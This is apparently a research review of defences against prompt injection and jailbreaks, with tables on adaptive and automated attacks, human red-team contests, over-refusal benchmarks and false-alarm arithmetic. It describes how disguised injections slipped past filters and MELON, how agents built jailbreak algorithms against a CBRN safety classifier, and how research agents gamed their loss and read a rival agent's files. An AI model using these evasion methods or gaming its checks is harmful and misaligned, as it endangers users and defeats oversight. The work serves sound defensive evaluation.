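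**Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. The search, which could see the detector's verdict and confidence, had a success rate of 71% against PIGuard and at least 90% against the other three. Many of the injections that got through looked like ordinary office notes and didn't openly try to override the user. A detector could hardly flag these without also blocking harmless messages, and PIGuard's resistance already came with a large drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

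Some defences rely on secret knowledge. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails, the text has presumably hijacked it. The reinforcement-learning attack got past this check by redefining the user's task rather than openly replacing it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text. The search attack had a 76% success rate against MELON without a description of how the defence worked. With one, it soon found injections that took effect in the user's real task but not in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

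The next table gives the results on AgentDojo for several underlying models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Llama 3.3 70B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% |
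| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% |

The 1% for Spotlighting comes from running it on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely improved even the static result. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini results fit that conclusion less well, because Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. However, Nasr and colleagues report high variation between runs of the search, so a single run can't show whether the improvement was real.

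### Budgets, combinations and comparisons

The search often needed far fewer than the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. Among successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and at most 46 with any of the defences. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Most of these defences would therefore have held up little better under a much lower query limit, although the 800 queries may have mattered for GPT-5 Mini, where the medians were higher.

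The study evaluated each defence separately, but real systems often use several at once. Nasr and colleagues' results allow a partial check of such combinations, because they tested Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of it, with the same added defences. The fine-tuning did not lower the attack success rate alongside Model Armor (82% on both models) or PIGuard (61% on Llama and 64% on MetaSecAlign). Alongside MELON, it lowered the rate from 95% to 84%. These combinations gave less protection than they would have if the defences failed independently.

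The success rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one the way its original paper had. Success could therefore mean making a model print a chosen word, give harmful instructions or send an email. They also used whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. Like the thirteen image defences re-attacked in 2020, these twelve were not a random sample.

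*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports milder results from a separate test of seven defences from the same four families. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 points. Both increases are partly due to the easier targets in the adaptive tests.

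That paper also suggests that such different defences fail in similar ways because each judges whether outside text looks or behaves like an injection, and an attacker can change the appearance while keeping the goal. The paper's own defence, RETA, trains the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA at most 10% of the time, though its designers ran the tests themselves.

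In the main study, Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, so that an injection can't add new ones. They excluded these systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and they note that such designs work only for a limited range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test designs that check an agent's actions from outside the model, using an attacker who knows the rules. It leaves open whether these defences will withstand attack or fail as the earlier ones did.

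### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It used 40 challenges built on AgentDojo, and participants beat all of them. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised their attempts. They saw each model under a false name and did not know whether a defence was in place. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it worked.

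The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search had a single run without restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

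A defence could make each attempt much less likely to succeed and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.4% chance each time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. But with Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These rates depend on who took part and how often they submitted, and Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who submitted repeatedly may account for most of the attempts.

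By late 2026, the newest models resisted many attacks written by people. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections from another public competition, the Gray Swan Arena, succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This was a static test, since it reused attacks from the competition. Earlier adaptive tests are hard to repeat on new models because most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger automated attacker, which could still make models that scored well on the public benchmarks follow injected instructions.

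## Adaptive attacks run by AI agents

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. For each defence, they read the paper, guessed why its tests might have been too weak, and checked the guess against the source code. They then wrote a loss function and chose a method to optimise it. When an attempt failed, they used what they learned to write the next one.

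This reasoning rules out a fixed program such as AutoAttack, which runs the same way on every defence. It may not rule out a coding agent, a language model that can read a paper, write and run code, and revise its work based on the results. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much of the job such agents can do.

### Breaking published image defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the whole attack to carry out. An agent receives the paper describing a defence and a working copy of the defence's code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The tester then runs the defended classifier on those images and counts its errors, so scoring needs no judge.

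To build the benchmark, the team filtered more than 600,000 preprints down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or came without instructions. The team got 51 implementations working, from 46 papers. They added 24 more from a Google self-study course, which had published defences rewritten for easy analysis.

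The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version. The others come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on research code, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
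| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real implementations. Tidy exercises are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with ordinary research code. Coding agents have improved a lot since 2025, so 37% is probably too low for current ones.

The successes are also hard to interpret, because other researchers had already published attacks on several of these defences and a model might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving the agent the attack paper, and its success rate hardly changed. They used early 2025 models, and a stronger one might make better use of the paper. A search that uses no gradients also breaks some of the defences, so an agent can sometimes succeed without understanding the defence.

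Even the ensemble failed to break 63% of the defences in the research code. Those defences could be weak, since the benchmark includes some that people had already broken. A designer who relied on these agents alone would have judged most of the defences in the collection robust.

### Improving the attack algorithm

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave an agent a narrower job. It had to improve the search algorithm behind white-box attacks such as GCG. The agent wrote only the algorithm, which then found the attack strings. It started with the code and results of 33 published methods and repeated four steps:

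1. Read the existing methods and their results.
2. Write a new version of the algorithm.
3. Run it with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Study the result and choose what to try next.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe before another model handles them. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithm on one harmful request, and the team then tested it on 40 others, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published method fooled the safeguard on 47.5% of these 40 requests, while algorithms from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%. An earlier version of Panfilov and colleagues' abstract reported lower rates, with 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing methods.

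In a second experiment, the agent tried to make three small models output random strings of tokens. The team compared the agent with an ordinary program for tuning settings, which had 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The agent beat the program's best result on its sixth attempt and finished with a loss about ten times lower.

The team then tested these algorithms on MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in outside data. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithm made the model output a chosen word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method. This is an easier task than making an agent steal data over several steps. The agent had not seen MetaSecAlign when it wrote the algorithm, so this was a strong generic attack rather than an adaptive one. The attack on the safeguard model was adaptive, because the agent developed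 it using feedback from that model.

The agents reached a much lower loss when they started with the full library of published methods. With all 33 methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on the random strings, compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. For an agent running GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. The agents that started with GCG alone still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method and download a model that the method needed.

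Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. Panfilov and colleagues think their set-up may have limited the agent, because it had to run a complete attack to test each idea. A lack of new ideas may not matter much for testing defences, since Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known techniques.

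The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude made the string longer than the rules allowed and started each search from the best string so far. The loss fell sharply, but the gain did not carry over to other requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the target text into the starting string. In another run, it looked through a competing agent's files and tried to build on what it found. The team stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. Tests on unseen cases revealed the first kind of cheating, but a person had to notice the others.

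*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) applies a similar loop to black-box jailbreaks in ordinary language. An agent edits a program that generates prompts, and three other models judge the answers. The paper compares three levels of freedom for the agent over 30 rounds of attacks on GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, the attack success rate averaged 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The unrestricted agent combined techniques and chose different ones for different kinds of request.

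AutoRISE produced two sets of 200 prompts for a total of $116. One set beat the strongest existing collection by an average of 17 percentage points on models the agent had not attacked. Once published, these prompts become a static test.

The judges had to be made more accurate before the loop could rely on them. With the first set of instructions, human labels confirmed only 66.5% of the answers marked as harmful, because the judges also counted answers that merely discussed a harmful topic. An agent could have raised its score by provoking such harmless discussions. New instructions raised the confirmed share to 91.3%.

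### Prompt injection with very little feedback

AutoDojo, the benchmark that exposed PIGuard, gives its attacker much less to work with. In each of six rounds, the attacking model analyses why some earlier injections worked more often than others, guesses what type of defence might be in place, and writes one new injection. AutoDojo places the injection in a document that several simulated users ask their agents to read, and counts the successes. The same injection has to work for all the users, because a real attacker wouldn't know what each user would ask.

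Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
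| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The attack gained most against filters that had blocked the static attack. In one successful case, the injection looked like part of an ordinary bill with new payment details. None of its sentences read as a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

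Such disguises work best when the user leaves the agent to choose its actions based on outside text. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an injected item looks like part of the task. Against PIGuard, the attack succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user had left the choice of action open, and in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything. The first figure comes from only 24 cases.

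Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE limit what the agent can do, rather than relying only on detecting hostile text. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but stayed low, and the other three defences still resisted the attack. On the other four models, the rate against Progent was between 0.5% and 4.6%, slightly above the static result on three of them. CaMeL resisted the attack best, but the agent could finish only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks with it. Some of the AutoDojo team had also helped design ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, so they had an interest in the results, although their attack weakened DRIFT and PIGuard.

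The figure for Progent may be too low. Progent uses a second language model to set its rules, and to save money the team developed the injections against a cheaper model than the one in the final test. Some of AutoDojo's scores are also below the static ones because it has to return a newly written injection even when an old one works better, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked best.

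Progent had a small effect on ordinary work in the first benchmark, but a much larger one in AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent.

### What the attacker learns between attempts

An attacker who tries many times may succeed through luck alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates luck from learning in a benchmark of 21 scenarios, in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps the full history of earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round without it. The attacks target single responses, and the defenders have no tools.

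| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the attacks stopped, so more attacks would probably have succeeded in a longer test.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so luck could explain much of the rise for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, letting only some attackers see their earlier attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, those attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while the others never succeeded.

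The benchmark's scenarios had been revised to let attacks develop over several rounds, which partly explains the difference between round 1 and round 15. The memory test is better evidence that the attackers learned from feedback.

The attackers' knowledge was often specific to the defender. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks unchanged, the attacks worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model but only 11.8% of the time on other models. The defenders also had different weaknesses. In a larger test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a secret password in 30 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. When an attacker forged a reviewer's score for a scientific paper, Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 runs and Opus in none. A stored set of attacks that worked on one of these models would have been a poor test of the other.

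*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also points to the value of feedback. It used automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests, and both models resisted most of them. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised their attempts.

### Large collections of similar attacks

Developers also use automated attacks to improve defences by collecting the attacks that work and training the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection doesn't always produce a stronger defence.

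The researchers compared two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. On 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three attacks it had not seen. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each model both by reinforcement learning and by imitation of recorded safe behaviour.

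The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks on 40 test cases. The last column is for attacks collected by a new tool the researchers built.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | New tool's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
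| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large, at 19 cases against 11. The others are one or two cases. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the percentages are higher than they would be for typical tasks.

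He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these features respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that the tool could satisfy such features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of these variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

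The new tool rewards attacks for using a new technique. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the tool reduces these descriptions to a set of basic techniques. It then scores how well the known techniques explain a new attack, from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

$$r=\text{success}\times(1-\text{explained})$$

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A working attack that the known techniques explain at 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, while one that they explain at 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the tool can't gain by writing nonsense.

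The new tool's collection gave the best defence in all four comparisons. It was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied enough. The evidence that repetition explains the result is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. He et al. have not checked the technique scores against human judgement, and they do not claim that repetition was the only cause.

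A high count of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was. Different attackers may also find different successful inputs. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs when they pooled the results of three attacking models as when they used the best one alone, although pooling took three times as many runs.

### Automated attack as a minimum standard

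Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should have to withstand attack by a research agent, and that claims of robustness are not credible otherwise. The case for this is strong, because a successful attack disproves a claim of robustness whether a person or a program found it, and running such an agent now costs little.

The 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is therefore too strong today. The agents did much of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand, although people still had to choose the attacker's goal, build the scoring and watch for cheating.

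A failed automated attack is much less informative than a successful one. AutoDojo succeeded against the PIGuard filter only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the larger search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time against the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures are not directly comparable because the target models and the attackers' resources differed, but a designer who had run only the smaller test could have badly overestimated the defence.

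More information does not always make an automated attacker stronger. When Ma and colleagues also gave their attacker the reason each injection had failed and its PIGuard score, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. A person might have noticed this and changed approach. More rounds did help, raising the success rate from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

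Sometimes the attack is weak against the model being tested. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, reports that AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved little on the original attacks. The paper left this result out of its adaptive tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defence. Ma and colleagues' own figures support that decision. On the same model without any defence, AutoDojo succeeded 16.5% of the time and the static attack 22.6%. A designer can check for this by running the attack on the undefended system first. If it rarely succeeds there, a low success rate with the defence in place is little evidence that the defence works.

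He and colleagues' test of their complete defence leaves another gap. Researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know how a defence works and for those who only learn by repeated attempts, so He and colleagues distinguish the two. Two automated searches, each with about 250 attempts per case, succeeded against the defence at most 10% of the time across three models. Both could learn from their attempts, but neither had instructions written for this defence. The defence trains an agent to check that each action serves the user's request, and an attacker who knew this could target the check itself. The attacking model was also small, with four billion parameters.

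Models used as attackers may also refuse to write certain attacks because of their safety training. Jain and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark and consider human red-teaming a necessary complement.

Designers could also tune their defences against a standard attacker, as they could with AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues reply that AutoDojo writes new injections for each defence it faces, so training a filter on its old ones would not be enough. That makes it harder to tune against than a stored list of injections. But its attacker still works from a small set of strategies, and a designer who ran it often enough could end up with a defence that resists those strategies and little else.

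## What clean accuracy and attacked accuracy leave out

A stronger attack gives a better estimate of accuracy under attack, but the results still cover only the ordinary test set and the same test set after one kind of modification. A deployed model also receives blurred photographs, unusual but harmless requests, and attacks its designers never considered. Its owner needs to know how many alarms will be false, whether the system keeps working during an attack, and which safeguard is responsible for the result.

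### Attack types outside the threat model

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack. Three limited the size of the pixel changes, each in a different norm. The others shifted colours, moved pixels short distances, warped the image, altered its JPEG encoding in two ways, or limited the visual difference from the original, as measured by a neural network. Each type ran at 20 strengths, which made 180 attacks per model.

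Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with a specialist, a small network adversarially trained on that one attack:

$$\text{score}(P)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the model under attack }P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under attack }P}$$

A model with 30% accuracy on an attack where the specialist reaches 60% scores 50. The highest average score was 67.76. When Dai and colleagues instead took each model's lowest score, the best of the 16 models reached only 3.30. Because a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, that model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly on the attack where it scored lowest, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

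The model with the best average score had a clean accuracy of 88.87%. The three models with the best worst-case scores had the lowest clean accuracies on the leaderboard, at about 72%, so someone choosing by clean accuracy would have rejected them first. Some training choices also affected the average and worst-case scores differently. In one experiment, longer training raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score.

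These results don't refute the designers' claims, because none of the models had been trained on all nine types of attack. Talluri also tested recent leaderboard models with several types of attack and reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

### Attacks on shifted data

Test images normally come from the same collection as the training images. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 adversarially robust models on images that differed from the training data in ordinary ways. Some came from newer collections of the same classes, and others had added noise, blur, fog or compression. The team attacked these images with the type of attack each model had been trained to resist. In a separate test, they attacked images without these differences, using six types of attack that the models had not been trained to resist.

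The table shows four CIFAR-10 models, named by training method. They are ranked against all models on the leaderboard, and the new rank is based on the average of the last two accuracy columns.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked, usual images | Attacked, shifted images | Six unseen attacks | Usual rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| HAT | 88.1% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
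| HE | 85.1% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |

On average, CIFAR-10 models trained for the usual pixel budget lost 18 points of attacked accuracy on shifted images and 18 points under the unseen attacks. On ImageNet, the losses were 27 and 22 points. HAT had a weakness that the usual table did not show: its attacked accuracy fell by 46 points on images with a common kind of random noise, compared with an average of 9.

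Attacked accuracy on ordinary images is still useful, because under many of the shifts, models that scored higher on it also had higher attacked accuracy on shifted images, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship was poor for attacks that move pixels or change colours. HE's rise of 67 places may overstate its robustness, because all the attacks were generic and one written for HE might lower its score.

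Models that resist attacks better can also cope worse with natural changes in the images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found this trade-off within the same architecture. The finding is compatible with the straight-line relationship in OODRobustBench, which concerns images that are both shifted and attacked. Clean accuracy would not reveal the trade-off, because the clean test set contains no shifted images.

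### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers usually test a language model's usefulness with tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code. Few of these tasks resemble a harmful request, so a defence can make the model refuse many legitimate questions about medicines or computer security without lowering its score. Over-refusal benchmarks test for this with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that many defence papers report general ability but leave these benchmarks out.

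Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of them on six commercial models in August 2026 while preparing a study of persuasion. Jordan counted an answer as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models, with a separate column for requests to Opus 5 that Anthropic's filter stopped before the model finished answering.

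| Benchmark | Opus 5, filter | Opus 5, model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 13.0% | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

XSTest, the oldest of these over-refusal benchmarks, no longer distinguishes between current models, but the newer ones do. Of the six models, Haiku 4.5 refused the largest share of harmful requests and also the largest share of harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject. Some refusals in OR-Bench may be defensible, because Beyer and colleagues consider many of its prompts ambiguous, such as a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt so that the user can learn the warning signs.

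A single refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses the right things. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stayed the same, but the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. The 19 models tested in May 2026 refused between less than 1% and about 95% of these prompts. Weidener and colleagues then measured how well each model separated the highest-risk group from the harmless one:

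$$J=\text{refusal rate on high-risk prompts}-\text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}$$

A model that refuses everything gets *J* = 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at refusing high-risk requests. Because even the high-risk prompts describe legitimate research, a high *J* shows that a model distinguishes between the groups but doesn't show that its refusals are correct.

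### False alarms when attacks are rare

The share of a detector's alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it raises 990 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are real. If a million inputs arrive and only one in 10,000 is an attack, the same detector raises 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real.

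| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

The detector is no worse than before, but only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, which is just under 1%. If people review the alarms, they must look at about 102 to find each attack. If the system blocks flagged inputs automatically, it turns away 9,999 harmless ones to stop 99 attacks. In general, with a share π of attacks, a detection rate *T* and a false-alarm rate *F*,

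$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Catching the last 1% of attacks would add one real alarm to the table. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would then be real. When attacks are rare, reducing the false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than slightly improving detection.

A small test can't measure such low rates. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless inputs still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 100. To rule out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless inputs and no false alarms.

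The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless inputs the tester chooses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tuned a detector to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same setting, it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench. Those prompts resemble harmful ones by design, so everyday traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, but a customer whose staff work in medicine or security might see a rate well above 1%.

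### Usefulness during an attack

For agents, *AgentDojo* (2024) reports the two usual scores, which it calls benign utility and targeted attack success rate. It adds a third, utility under attack, which is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

According to Talluri, the benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 attacked cases, and GPT-4o's utility fell from 69% without attacks to 45% with them. The usual two columns do not include the 45%, and a reader cannot work it out from the attack success rate, because an agent may complete neither the attacker's task nor the user's.

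*CT0* (2026) reports a test of an agent on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 cases, and the agent completed the user's task in 42. A filter that looked for fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent then completed the user's task in only 18 cases. In the other 46, neither the attacker nor the user got the intended result. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would have succeeded more often with the filter than without it.

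The same test also shows why the table must include benign utility. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 23 to 13 of 32. Another allowed only 2 successful attacks, with 22 ordinary tasks still completed. Ma and colleagues found a similar loss of benign utility with PIGuard.

Sometimes an attack fails because the agent does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a test of a prompt-injection defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions. In the logs, it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details, so the researchers told it that it had enough information and should act without asking for clarification. They also counted attempts at the attacker's action that failed because of missing or wrong details, which AgentDojo's strict measure treats as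 failed attacks.

### The share of refusals that comes from the guard

Many language-model systems put a guard in front of the model, so a harmful request can fail in two ways. The guard may block it, or the model may refuse it because of its own safety training. In published results, researchers usually add the two together and credit the defence with the total.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested one text-only guard with two open models, using 100 harmful prompts in each condition. They counted the guard's blocks separately from the models' own responses. This required no new tests, because the guard gives a fixed reply when it blocks a request and the model never sees that request.

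| Text the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the first result just by turning the words into an image. In a separate comparison, the same guard blocked all 100 plainly written requests as text and none of them as images. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of 100 either way. On one model, a system with the image-reading guard refused 100 requests and a system with a text-only guard refused a similar number, 91, even though the first guard had blocked 99 requests and the second none.

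The third result can happen only in tests, because benchmarks often store the plain request alongside the disguised one, while an attacker on a deployed system sends only the disguised version. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard code for another defence they studied had only one field for the prompt, so it could not distinguish the plain request from the disguised one. They also inspected four other sets of test code and a widely used benchmark, but found no published score that this mistake had demonstrably inflated.

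The model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway, so the guard's share of refusals doesn't measure its benefit. To measure the benefit, a tester has to run the same attacks without the guard. When the guard checked the text an attacker would really send, it lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 points. When it checked the plain request instead, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points. Weak attacks don't explain this overestimate, because the attacks were the same in both conditions.

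In another part of the study, the defence with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests, which means much of its apparent safety came from refusing almost every request.

### Overlap between stacked safeguards

Companies often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

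$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two safeguards each let through 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, 4% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% get past both, and with perfect correlation the second safeguard adds nothing.

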